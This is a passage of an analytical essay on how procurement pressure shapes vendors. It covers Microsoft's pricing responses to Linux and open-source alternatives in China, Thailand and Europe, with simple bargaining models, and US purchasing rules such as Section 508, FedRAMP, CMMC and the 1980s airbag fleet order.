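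The remaining explanation is purchasing pressure. The best testimony for it comes from Zhongyuan Zheng, a vice-president of Red Flag, in an interview excerpted in LWN's *China's Red Flag Sees Desktop as Linux Battlefield* (2005). Zheng said that when provinces and cities replaced their illegal software, they compared Linux and Windows on performance, capabilities and price. A discount could therefore win a sale. But Zheng was selling Linux, and his claim that it ran on about 30 percent of Chinese desktops is hard to reconcile with Fortune's figure for Windows.

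Beijing's 2006 discount is therefore the only price concession from these years clearly tied to government buying. Without knowing its size, we cannot tell whether Microsoft was responding to Linux or giving a large customer an ordinary volume discount. The threat of Linux probably helped governments get access to the source code, although Microsoft offered that access worldwide. The student package and the Vista price cut were for people who bought their own software, and nothing in the record connects them with a government purchase.

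### Buying Chinese

"Open-source policy" also poorly describes what Chinese governments were doing. Thévenet, O'Riordan and colleagues (2023), in *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report*, a study for the European Commission, find plenty of industrial support for open source in China but no formal procurement policy on its use in public administration. In August 2003 Chinese newspapers reported that ministries would have to buy Linux-based software at their next upgrade, but the reports specified *domestically produced* software, and Microsoft said it had no confirmation of any government plan to stop buying foreign products.

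The Government Procurement Law bound agencies to prefer domestic goods, but officials struggled to define "domestic". A draft rule of March 2005 required that a Chinese person or organisation hold the copyright and that at least half the development cost arise in China. The government agreed to withdraw the draft that July, after foreign suppliers and US officials objected, according to *Agencies Limit Foreign Role in Government Procurement of Equipment, Software* (2006), published by CECC, a US congressional commission on China. In 2006 a senior copyright official was encouraging agencies to buy "home-made software", a category that could include foreign firms' products if half the added value was Chinese.

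Under this kind of preference, a proprietary Chinese program like Kingsoft's qualifies, but a foreign version of Linux may not. Linux was useful because a Chinese company could build an operating system on it without starting from scratch. A foreign vendor gains more by investing in China than by offering a discount, and Microsoft invested a good deal there.

The Red Flag company closed in 2014, although a community still maintains its software. The government's efforts seem to have shifted to Kylin, a project that began in 2001 and moved to Linux in 2010.

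### From the Windows 8 ban to the approved list

In 2014 the agency that buys for China's central government excluded Windows 8 from new government computers, citing security (ITPro, *Windows 8 banned by Chinese government*). Chinese regulators also investigated Microsoft as a monopoly that year, and officials worried about American surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency. Microsoft responded with a special edition of Windows 10 for Chinese agencies and some state-owned companies. It planned to distribute this edition through a joint venture with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group and include antivirus software chosen by the Chinese side, according to Leswing (2015), *Microsoft Cozies Up to China With a Custom Version of Windows*. The first customers in 2017 were China Customs, the city of Shanghai and a state-controlled IT company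 (Fortune, 2017).

Of all Microsoft's concessions to China, this one has the clearest tie to government buying. The government refused a product, and Microsoft built a different one to regain its business. Microsoft changed the software and who controlled its distribution, but reports of the deal don't mention a lower price.

It worked for less than a decade. In 2022 the government told central agencies and state-backed companies to replace foreign-branded PCs with Chinese ones within two years, which meant replacing at least 50 million machines at central level alone, according to Bloomberg's *China orders government, state firms to dump foreign PCs* (2022). The current purchasing standards followed in December 2023. Under the Ministry of Finance notice *关于印发《操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）》的通知* (2024), party and government bodies at township level and above must make passing a "safe and reliable"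 assessment a condition of eligibility for any operating system they buy. Other public bodies may leave this requirement out. The ministry's accompanying standard, *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）* (2023), also sets technical requirements that bidders must meet to be eligible and that earn no extra score, such as compatibility with several families of processor, including Chinese designs.

Data Center Dynamics reported that the first list of approved products had 18 processors, six operating systems and 11 databases. All the processors and operating systems came from Chinese companies, and the operating systems were based on Linux, according to a Financial Times article carried by the NZ Herald. Applicants must hand over their complete development documentation and code, and the most important criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China.

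According to Hsiao's *China unveiled secure list of CPU, OS, DMBS*, the list comes from CNITSEC, a testing agency. CNITSEC appears to be the body that signed Microsoft's source-code agreement in 2003 under a slightly different English name. Letting the agency read the Windows code is no longer enough for Microsoft to keep its place in government offices.

The rules have exceptions, and some are known only from press reports. Procurement officials told the Financial Times in 2024 that they could still buy some computers with foreign processors and Windows, though one in Shenzhen now had to register and explain purchases of foreign processors. State-owned companies reportedly have until 2027 to replace foreign software, under an order known as Document 79. But the public version of that document, SASAC's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises*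 (2022), does not mention foreign software. Since 1 January 2026, domestic products have had a 20 percent price advantage in government purchasing, as explained in SESEC's *China to Grant 20% Price Edge for Domestic Goods in Government Procurement*. The draft of that rule mainly concerned industrial products, according to the Global Times, so the rule may have little effect on software purchases.

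In August 2026 the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies to uninstall the special edition of Windows 10, months before its planned retirement in February 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources in an article ChinaTechNews reprinted as *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026). The sources cited data security concerns but named no specific flaw, and Microsoft said it knew of no security incident affecting the product. The likely replacements are two Chinese versions of Linux, KylinOS and UOS. The change is gradual and does not cover the whole government, according to Linux Magazine's *China Switching from Windows to Linux*.

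Microsoft now has less to lose in China than Gates expected in 2007, when he was certain that the country would eventually be its biggest market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Congress in 2023 that China brought in 1.5 percent of the company's revenue. Much of its Chinese business is now with private companies. Bloomberg reported that ByteDance alone was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, more than Fortune's estimate of Microsoft's total sales in China in 2007.

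## Why a believable alternative lowers a vendor's price

The Peru and China cases provide no clear record of Microsoft charging a government less because it might otherwise have used FLOSS. Economic theory still gives good reasons to expect such discounts, and prices did fall in a few other places. The theory also helps explain why Microsoft so often offered governments something other than a discount.

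### The highest price a buyer will accept

Suppose a city has to choose between renewing its licences for a proprietary office suite and moving to a free one. Call the value of the proprietary suite V, the value of the free suite W and the switching cost S, all in dollars per seat over the life of the contract. If the city renews at a price p, it gains V − p. If it switches, it pays no licence fee but bears the switching cost, so it gains W − S. It will renew only if V − p is at least as large as W − S, which means that

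p ≤ V − (W − S)

Say the proprietary suite is worth $250 a seat and the free one, which lacks some features, is worth $180. If switching costs $60, moving would leave the city $120 better off than having no suite at all, so the most it will pay to stay is $130. If switching costs only $20, the most it will pay is $90. With no alternative, it would pay up to $250. (The same is true if switching costs more than the free suite is worth, because then the city has no real alternative.)

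Each dollar cut from the switching cost lowers this ceiling by a dollar, so a city can gain from preparing to leave even if it never does. With 10,000 seats, reducing S from $60 to $20 could save it $400,000 at the next renewal. One way to reduce S is to store documents in open formats, which other programs can read without conversion.

A customer may also stay because it likes the product. Hong and Rezende studied the choice between Windows and Linux on servers, using a survey that covered more than 100,000 American business sites a year from 2000 to 2004. They found that switching costs mattered, but that estimates of those costs were far too high if they did not account for some firms preferring the system they had. The vendor can charge the same premium whether customers stay because of switching costs or preference. But a government trying to lower the price needs to know which reason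 applies, because a retraining budget does little to move staff who think Windows is better.

The price can be lower than the $130 ceiling. A copy costs the vendor almost nothing, so any price between zero and that ceiling leaves both sides better off than no deal, and they have to bargain over the exact price. *Why Open Source Software Matters for Government and Civic Tech* (Pollock 2016) describes governments as poor bargainers.

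The vendor also has to believe that the city would switch. It doesn't know the city's switching cost, S, and the city has an incentive to understate it. Suppose the vendor thinks S is either $60 or $20 a seat. At a price of $130 a seat, it keeps the city only if S is $60, while at $90 it keeps the city either way. If it sees a 20 percent chance that S is $20, charging $130 earns it $104 a seat on average, so it holds its price. If it sees a 40 percent chance, charging $130 earns it only $78 on average, so it cuts its price to $90. The break-even point is about 31 percent.

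A press release about Linux costs a city nothing, so it should barely change the vendor's estimate of how likely the city is to switch. A staffed pilot or a budget for retraining is more convincing, because a city that was bluffing would be less willing to spend the money.

Microsoft executives seem to have thought along these lines. In a quarterly filing to the US securities regulator on 31 January 2003, the company warned that open-source software might force it to lower prices, and it mentioned the campaigns to make governments mandate FLOSS. Companies list many risks in such filings, and in *Microsoft Filing Advises of Price Cuts* (Galli, 2003), Peter Houston, a senior Microsoft director, said the warning was not a prediction. He said Microsoft would have to consider lower prices if adoption of open-source software rose, so he was watching how many customers actually switched. He saw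 no evidence yet that Microsoft needed to cut prices, although government bodies in Britain, France, Germany, China, Australia and Brazil had already taken steps towards FLOSS.

### What one discount costs elsewhere

A vendor with many customers has another reason to hold its price. Suppose it charges everyone $130 a seat and learns that a city with 10,000 seats will leave unless the price falls to $90. The cut is worth making if only the city gets it, since it brings in $900,000 that the vendor would otherwise lose. But the vendor loses $40 a seat on every other customer who hears of the deal and gets the same price. If more than 22,500 other seats get the discount, those losses exceed $900,000 and the vendor would have done better to let the city go.

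The vendor can avoid this by giving the city $40 a seat in some other form. If the city wanted training, $400,000 of it for free is as good as the discount, and other buyers still see a price of $130. Microsoft's gift to Peru fits this approach, and so does letting governments read the Windows source code, which cost little and set no new price for Windows. A vendor can also sell a cheap edition that its richer customers won't want, or give a discount and refuse to disclose its size, as Microsoft did with Beijing in 2006.

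The theory is hard to test if vendors hide their discounts. The lack of any recorded discount in Peru is then weaker evidence against it than it looks. But secrecy could be used to explain the missing record even if Microsoft had never given anyone a discount, so the theory has to be tested on cases where the price was public.

Thailand is the best of these examples. In 2003 its government sponsored a programme to sell cheap computers to households. Microsoft at first declined to take part, and the government chose Linux. According to *Microsoft Loses to Linux in Thailand Struggle* (Webster, 2003), Microsoft then cut its combined price for Windows and Office from nearly $600 to $37 to stop Linux from dominating the project. Other reports put the new price at $40. The cut applied to Thai-language versions of the basic editions, so the old and new prices were for slightly different products.

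The case fits the formula well. People buying their first computer have no files to convert and no habits to unlearn, so S was close to zero and Microsoft could charge only for the advantage of Windows over Linux. That advantage may have been small, since Webster reports that beginners found the Thai edition of Linux easier to learn. The alternative was also believable because the government had already chosen it. Gartner found that most applicants chose Windows after the price cut.

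Linux was one of several pressures on the price. Many Thai households could not have paid $600 for any software. The Register's *2004*, an analysis from the end of 2003, attributes the cut to cheap illegal copies and does not mention Linux as a cause. The Thai case shows that Microsoft could cut its price from $600 to about $40 under pressure, but not how much of the cut was due to Linux.

Other governments noticed Microsoft's deal with Thailand. Israel's finance ministry had suspended purchases from Microsoft, and its general licence agreement was about to expire while departments were trying to cut their computing budgets by 25 percent. OpenOffice, a free office suite, looked good enough to replace Microsoft's, and the ministry refused to pay more than the Thai price. Microsoft replied that the Thai deal was strictly a one-off, as one would expect from a vendor worried about setting a precedent.

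The Register published its analysis on the day the agreement expired, so it covers Israel's demand but not the outcome. Its figure of $130 to $186 a desk for Israel's existing terms could be either the discount or the discounted price. Israel's threat was also incomplete, because departments could still make their own deals with Microsoft, and some buyers, especially in the military, wanted Microsoft's products and had US aid to pay for them.

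British schools had meanwhile settled for a promise that they would pay 20 to 37 percent less than they "might have." The saving depends on what they would otherwise have paid, which the agreement does not specify.

In Thailand, Microsoft limited the precedent set by its low price partly by selling Windows in Thai, which few customers outside the country had any use for. It followed this with Windows XP Starter Edition, a stripped-down version for Thailand and Malaysia that it then planned to sell throughout Asia. Selling a weaker product cheaply is a standard way to reach poorer customers without offering the same price to those who can pay more, and it would have appealed to Microsoft even without competition from Linux.

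### Taiwan's settlement and Munich's exit

The price cut that CSIS lists for Taiwan is not clear evidence of purchasing pressure, because Microsoft was under a competition investigation there early in 2003. Directions on Microsoft's *New Prices, Deals Boost Asian Prospects* (2003) reports that, to settle the case, the company cut the prices of major products such as Windows XP and Office XP by 14 to 54.5 percent and began selling Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Access separately. The government had also been promoting FLOSS to lower its licence fees, so both pressures were present.

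A rival product lets the city in the example take only its own business elsewhere. A regulator can penalise the vendor across the whole market, so the vendor will give up more to settle. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft expected other governments to use the Taiwanese prices as a precedent, but a government that wanted to copy Taiwan would have needed a competition case, not just a Linux pilot.

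Munich actually left Microsoft, although it later returned. The city decided in 2003 to replace Windows on 14,000 desktops, according to Linux Today's *An Open Question*. A city that leaves saves its licence fees but can't collect a discount. Part of the benefit goes to the next city that threatens to leave, because the vendor has just seen a customer of that size do it and is more likely to believe the threat. Munich's return presumably made such threats less believable.

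### Windows and Linux over time

The formula covers a single sale. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models repeated sales, with a new group of buyers arriving in every period. Each buyer either pays Microsoft's price for Windows or takes Linux for free. Both systems improve as more people use them, because users report faults and other companies write programs for them, but Linux gains more from each extra user. The model has no switching cost, so even the keenest buyer will pay no more than V − W for Windows.

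Competition from Linux makes Microsoft charge less than a monopolist would. Windows can survive however fast Linux improves through use, provided that the influence of past sales doesn't fade too quickly. Each copy of Windows sold today makes Windows more valuable in the future and Linux less valuable, so Microsoft accepts lower profits now to protect its lead. If Microsoft cared only about current profits, Linux would eventually replace Windows.

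A discount is thus partly an investment for Microsoft, because keeping a customer on Windows keeps the gap between V and W wide for the next group of buyers. Switching costs would presumably strengthen this effect, since the customer would also collect more files and habits that tie it to Windows. A government that wins a good price may have less bargaining power at the next renewal.

The same model also covers governments that commit to Linux whatever Windows costs. If enough of these buyers would otherwise have chosen Windows, Microsoft leaves the market. Society gains if Linux has greater potential than Windows and can lose if it doesn't. Even without such commitments, having both systems can be worse for society than a Windows monopoly, because software companies divide their efforts between the two.

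Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also compared 22 countries and found that Linux sold better against Windows on servers in the 10 countries where public bodies promoted FLOSS. This finding deserves little weight because the sales figures are for 2001, while the policies were coded from documents published up to early 2003, so some policies may have come after the sales they are supposed to explain. The researchers also coded China's government as neither promoting nor using FLOSS, although Beijing's city government had ordered Linux in 2001. The comparison covers only market share, so it doesn't show whether anyone paid less.

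Their result on piracy is more useful. In the same 22 countries Linux did worse where more people copied software illegally, which agrees with what Gates said about China. (In a larger sample of 45 countries the link was weaker, and statistically marginal.)

Buyers who expect to keep a system for years care about its future value as well as its present value. When the model includes such buyers, Microsoft can raise its price by making customers doubt that Linux has a future. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat interpret some of Steve Ballmer's remarks this way, including his question about who would take over if a lead Linux developer moved on. González's warnings to Villanueva about security and support would have had the same effect on a buyer who believed them, by lowering W or raising S.

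Varian and Shapiro's *Linux Adoption in the Public Sector* (2003) also approaches government use of Linux through the economics of software markets and the differences between commercial and open-source development. The economic literature of the period therefore explains fairly well why competition from a free product should matter, but it offers much less on how much any particular government saved.

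### The case against a legal preference

Sieverding (2008), in *Choice in Government Software Procurement*, argues that governments should not prefer FLOSS. He wants officials to compare products case by case on objective criteria, since software changes quickly and the best solution may combine FLOSS and proprietary products. He thinks a preference can lock a government in just as a vendor can. He supports this with a 2004 decision in which Brazil's Supreme Court suspended a state law favouring FLOSS, partly because the law had judged one kind of product superior before any tender took place.

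A binding mandate to use open-source software removes any reason for Microsoft to offer a discount. A government that only has to compare offers can still choose Microsoft, so Microsoft has something to gain from bidding lower.

Sieverding is less convincing about customers who already depend on one vendor. Pollock, who argues for public support of open source, begins his argument with these customers. Software costs nothing to copy, switching is expensive, and nobody knows what users will need in ten years. He thinks buyers, especially governments, underestimate the cost of lock-in. If he is right, a neutral comparison of today's bids favours the product an agency already has, which is roughly what happened under Peru's law.

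Officials could stay neutral and still deal with this problem by adding to each bid the cost of leaving that supplier later. The US budget office's 2004 memorandum, which Sieverding cites with approval, already told agencies to consider the total cost of ownership, and including the cost of leaving would be a modest extension.

### Schleswig-Holstein and the new European migrations

Governments in Europe are again trying to leave Microsoft, this time citing mainly digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own systems and data. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone furthest. Its digital minister planned to replace Microsoft Office wherever possible across 30,000 workplaces by September 2025 (Schrödter 2024, *Schleswig-Holsteins Digitale Souveränität gestalten*). By December 2025, almost 80 percent of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, a free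 office suite. The rest still needed Word or Excel because specialised applications depended on them.

Email was harder. In a letter to the state parliament, *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein, 2025), Schrödter reported that the state had moved over 29,000 mailboxes since April. To spare employees extra work, it had also moved all their old calendar entries, more than nine million so far. This overloaded the database, and at times the delays in scheduling meetings were unacceptable. Technicians redesigned the database over several evenings in September and postponed some moves, including the state police's. Opposition politicians brought an urgent motion in parliament that month, and the state's data protection commissioner advised a slower pace, according to heise online's *Open source migration*. The state finished moving all of its more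 than 44,000 mailboxes on 2 October.

heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that Schrödter's ministry expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off €9 million for that year's conversion and development work. The ministry concluded that the investment would pay for itself in less than a year. That estimate is too generous, because the €9 million leaves out everything the state spent before 2026. The year of the savings is also uncertain, since slides by Schrödter assign the €15 million to 2025.

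Taken at face value and spread over 30,000 workplaces, these sums come to €500 a year per workplace in licences and a one-off €300 for switching. If the state uses the new software for five years, switching costs €60 a year. By the formula, staying with Microsoft would make sense only if its products were worth at least €440 a year more per workplace than the free ones. That is a high bar, but it would fall to €220 if the state has 60,000 computers, the number given in *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026), an interview with Schrödter.

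These figures also leave out the time that employees lost. Kianusch Stender, a Social Democrat in the state parliament, told a newspaper that far fewer than 80 percent of employees could work properly with the new programs. In a later survey 49 percent of state employees rated the change positively, a mixed result, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). The state has continued the switch, and heise online (2026) reported in September that over 200 employees of the state chancellery had moved from Windows to Linux.

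None of these accounts mentions a lower offer from Microsoft. The state wants independence from a foreign supplier, and a cheaper licence wouldn't provide that. In the formula, independence adds to W, and if it adds enough, there is no price at which the state will stay. Microsoft may also prefer losing one German state to showing the others that a threat to leave can win a lower price.

Its exit could still weaken Microsoft's position with those others. In the letter, Schrödter offers to share the state's experience with anyone who follows, and Open-Xchange, the company behind the new mail system, agreed to improve the database queries for all its customers. Both should lower S for the next government. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans to move more than 50,000 employees in the long term (LKZ, *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern verabschiedet sich von Microsoft*, 2026). Hamburg wanted to leave in 2020 and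 is now trying again (Mehammer, *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft*, 2026).

Switching is still expensive. A study for Swiss public administrations found that replacing Microsoft 365 would mean high costs, extra work for staff and the loss of some functions, according to Netzwoche's *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen* (2026). Vendors can use such studies to judge whether a government's threat to switch is believable.

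In June 2025, international media reported that Denmark's digital ministry was leaving Microsoft, based on its plan to try a LibreOffice-based suite. Two weeks after the minister's first interview, the ministry clarified that the project was much smaller than first described and that it had no concrete plans to phase out Microsoft completely. Compare the Cloud's *What European Governments Have Actually Achieved With Open Source* adds that Windows stayed in use and that the ministry published neither the number of participants nor any costs. Any vendor that had come to think Denmark was more willing to leave could then revise that view.

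France has the longest record of moving government desktops off Windows and the largest unproven plan to do so. Its Gendarmerie, a national police force, has used Linux on desktops since 2008 and had it on 103,164 workstations by June 2024, about 97 percent of its total. A European Commission case study, which Compare the Cloud summarises, estimated total savings of €7 million a year in 2009 and savings on licences alone of €2 million a year after 2014. In April 2026 the French government's digital directorate reportedly ordered ministries to move about 2.5 million workstations off Windows, but by August the government had not published the order.

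The French savings of two million euros over 103,164 workstations come to about €19 each, which is hard to reconcile with Schleswig-Holstein's €500. The French force had fewer Linux machines in 2014, Microsoft's products and prices have changed, and the two governments may not be counting the same licences. Even so, a 25-fold difference is a good reason not to apply either figure to another government.

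Britain has stayed with Microsoft and negotiated as a single large customer. Its five-year agreement, in force since November 2024, covers Microsoft's office, cloud and AI products across the public sector. Pooling purchases gives the government more business to withhold but does not make leaving easier. The country's competition authority may have made it easier in March 2026, when it accepted commitments from cloud providers on switching, the cost of moving data out and compatibility between services.

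## When purchasing rules changed products and conduct

A vendor cuts its price to avoid losing a sale. A government that sets a purchasing requirement relies on the same fear, but the vendor has to change its product or conduct to keep the sale. US public bodies have required accessible software, secure cloud services, cars with airbags and green buildings, among other things. Some of these requirements seem to have changed whole markets, while officials withdrew or suspended others before they had much effect. Only the effects of the green-building rules have been studied carefully.

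### When a vendor accepts a requirement

Let G be the profit a vendor expects from government sales and C the value of the resulting credential with other customers. Let K be the cost of meeting the requirement. The vendor will comply if

G + C > K

Suppose a software company expects $3 million in profit from federal sales over the life of a contract, and an outside security test would cost it $3.5 million. Federal sales alone don't justify the test, but if the certificate also brings in $1 million in profit from banks and hospitals that trust it, the company comes out $500,000 ahead. A rival a tenth of its size would gain only $400,000 in all. The rival's test may cost nearly as much because its product is similar, so the rival will probably give up its federal sales.

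A vendor that already does what the government asks can comply at almost no cost and without changing its conduct. The government improves conduct only among vendors that fall short today and still find it worth paying to catch up. It can enlarge that group by paying part of the cost of complying, K.

Vendors also have to guess whether the requirement will last. If the government drops it before enforcing it, a vendor that waited keeps its sales and avoids the cost of complying. For the company in the example, complying costs $3.5 million either way and is worth $4 million only if the rule survives, assuming the certificate is worthless otherwise. The company should therefore wait unless it thinks the rule has more than an 87.5 percent chance of surviving. Lobbying can lower that chance, which gives vendors another reason to wait.

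### One product or two

A vendor that complies must then decide whether to change its product for everyone or make a separate government version. Say the new feature adds c to the cost of each unit, and other customers would pay w extra for it. If the vendor sells N units to those customers, and a separate version would cost D to develop and maintain, a single product is cheaper when

N × (c − w) < D

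For software, the cost of adding a feature to each unit, c, is close to zero, so a single product is usually cheaper unless other customers dislike the feature. For physical goods, c can be large. General Motors sold fleet buyers some 2006–09 models without side airbags, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM No Longer Allowing Fleets to Opt-Out of Airbags* (2009). Buyers saved $145 a vehicle and chose this option for tens of thousands of cars, many of them models that GM advertised as having side airbags as standard. GM ended the option with its 2010 models.

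Requirements about conduct can split a business in the same way. A contractor can move its government work to one well-protected network and leave the rest of the company as it was. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced AI models tailored for government use by September 2025. A rule that covers only how a vendor hosts the government's version does nothing for other customers, but a rule about how the vendor tests the underlying model would probably benefit them too.

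### Accessible software and secure clouds

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act is the usual example of a purchasing rule that changed a product for everyone. It requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors who want federal business have to document how their products conform, so the first evidence of conformance comes from the vendors themselves.

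Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents, and that vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines. In the terms used above, C was large and c was small. This account is plausible, but Tillipman discusses Section 508 only briefly, in an article about AI policy, and gives no figures for compliance, cost or the number of products that changed. Vendors may also have had other reasons to make their software accessible, including disability laws unrelated to purchasing.

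The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets a common security baseline for cloud services used by federal agencies. A single agency would struggle to judge a large cloud provider's security, and the shared baseline means each agency does not have to repeat the analysis. Vendors also benefit, because meeting one baseline helps them sell to many agencies.

FedRAMP began as guidance from the White House budget office on how agencies should authorise cloud services. It soon became a practical condition of selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Tillipman expects many federal schemes of this kind to become requirements in the same way. She argues that an evaluation factor can at first be more powerful than a mandate, because vendors start to adapt before one is announced.

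FedRAMP clearly affected who could sell to the government, but Tillipman offers no evidence on whether it made cloud services safer. Finding out would take something like a comparison of security breaches at authorised and unauthorised providers that accounts for more careful companies being more likely to seek authorisation.

### Defence contractors and the missing assessors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how long a requirement can take when vendors resist it. It is a tiered set of security controls for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on such information, and the Pentagon established the programme in 2019. Contractors lobbied against it, and Tillipman says they narrowed the programme and slowed it for years.

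Much of the dispute was about who should check that contractors protected the information, which they already had to do. The programme's first phase lets the Pentagon require contractors to assess themselves. The second would have made outside assessments compulsory for many contractors from 10 November 2026, according to Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*.

In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reported that government research had suggested the phase would drive many businesses out of defence work. One estimate put the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion. The acceptance test predicts this for small suppliers because K doesn't shrink in proportion to their sales. The Pentagon also needs those suppliers, so their threat to leave was believable, which reversed the usual bargaining positions.

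There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number at around 100 and quoted experts who thought the Pentagon needed thousands. A shortage like this makes contractors wait longer and pay more for assessments, which raises K for everybody.

The Pentagon then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), though the respondents were the companies that would have had to pay. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the programme should rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in universities, asked for more flexible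 requirements and better access to the Pentagon's experts. In late October the review task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

For now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some evaluations of its own. Two industry surveys from August 2026 suggest why self-assessment is a weak check. Contractors had become more confident that they complied, but their ability to prove it had not kept up (Kovacs 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*).

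The requirement may still be having some effect. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, already had the second-level certificate or were still working towards it, and that few had changed their security spending. They may expect the rule to return, or find the certificate useful with other customers. But contractors who answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most. None of these surveys measured whether attackers stole less defence information.

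### A signature for secure software

The US government's rules on secure software asked vendors for an attestation but included no outside check. In May 2021, after several serious cyber incidents, President Biden ordered agencies to improve the security of the software they used. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responded with a framework of secure development practices. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to have their vendors state that they followed NIST's guidance, and in March 2024 the White House approved a common form for these statements, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

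The rule had little time to work. The Trump administration first withdrew a Biden directive that would have written the form into the federal purchasing rulebook, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026, 22 months after the form's approval, it cancelled the requirement. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and told each agency to set its own policy. Agencies may still use the form, and their contracts may require vendors to supply a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, on request.

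Vought was right that the benefits were unproven, but his memorandum gives no evidence of the burden. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, the industry group he directs, did not find the attestation especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. He adds that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the whole framework.

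That explains the low cost, but it also means the form probably changed little at such companies. If it had an effect, it was on vendors with weaker programmes, who had to improve them, stop selling to the government or sign a false statement. There seems to be no published count of how many did each.

The cancellation may even raise costs for some vendors. With a common form, a company could prepare one statement for many agencies. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty under the new approach, because each agency can now ask for something different (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

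### Five thousand cars with airbags

In the 1980s the US federal government used a purchase to keep airbag technology alive after dropping a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Raymond Peck, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cancelled the rule in October 1981, but he still liked airbags and asked the American carmakers to offer them voluntarily. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) reports that General Motors and Chrysler showed little interest, but Ford was still paying for a mothballed pilot plant that could make airbags.

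Peck and Ford worked out a plan for GSA to request bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver-side airbags. The government announced the plan in April 1983 without mentioning that it already had a willing supplier, and a year later Ford said it would supply the cars. Ford had to test the airbag system before delivery, and NHTSA would judge the results against federal safety standards, according to *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. NHTSA paid the extra cost of the airbags, which GAO put at about $1,050 a car, or $5.25 million for the fleet.

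Ford's decision is easy to understand because it already had the plant and the government was covering most of the cost. Ford also hoped for enough orders from private fleets to bring the total to 35,000 cars. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, Dole (1985), then transportation secretary, said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to sell airbags to the public and encourage private businesses to buy them for their fleets.

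Few consumers bought airbags at first. Ford offered them as an $830 option on two 1986 models and by May 1987 had sold 1,453 cars with them, fewer than a third of the government's order. It then temporarily cut the price from $815 to $295. Ford vice-president Helen Petrauskas told Albaum that news stories about drivers surviving severe crashes did more to overcome people's doubts than any of the company's sales efforts.

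The government's Ford Tempos had covered an estimated 250 million miles by March 1989, and their airbags had inflated in 126 crashes, according to Roberts (1989) in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*. No driver in those crashes is known to have suffered a severe or critical injury. One driver died in another crash, when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 mph and the impact destroyed the car's electrical system before the airbag could inflate. Roberts had no comparison group of similar cars without airbags, and GAO had warned in 1984 that the fleet was too small to give statistically significant evidence on injuries.

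It is also hard to say how far the order helped airbags to spread, because a new federal rule soon followed. In July 1984, after the Supreme Court had found Peck's cancellation unlawful, Dole ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts. Even Ford planned at first to comply mainly with motorised belts. By Albaum's account, it changed its plans because the government agreed in 1987 to let a car with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt satisfy the rule until September 1993. Ford had promised to put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars if it got this extension. Chrysler made them standard on six car lines in 1988, when the federal deadline was close, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988).

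Albaum thinks that Peck's efforts helped make driver airbags available before Dole's rule took effect. Albaum sat on the board of an insurers' institute that campaigned for airbags and doesn't present himself as neutral, but his claim is modest. The purchase gave Ford a reason to engineer an airbag for an inexpensive car and gave the government a fleet in which to observe how airbags performed. The regulation was probably responsible for most of the later adoption of airbags.

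### Green buildings in California

None of these cases offers a comparison with similar vendors or markets that faced no requirement. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) provides such a comparison for buildings. It examines whether private developers used an environmental standard more often after their city required it for its own new buildings.

The standard was nearly always Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), which a non-profit council runs. A building earns points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of contaminated land, and the total determines its level of certification. The fees came to roughly $2,500 a project, and the extra design work and paperwork for a typical project cost about $30,000, before any spending on better materials.

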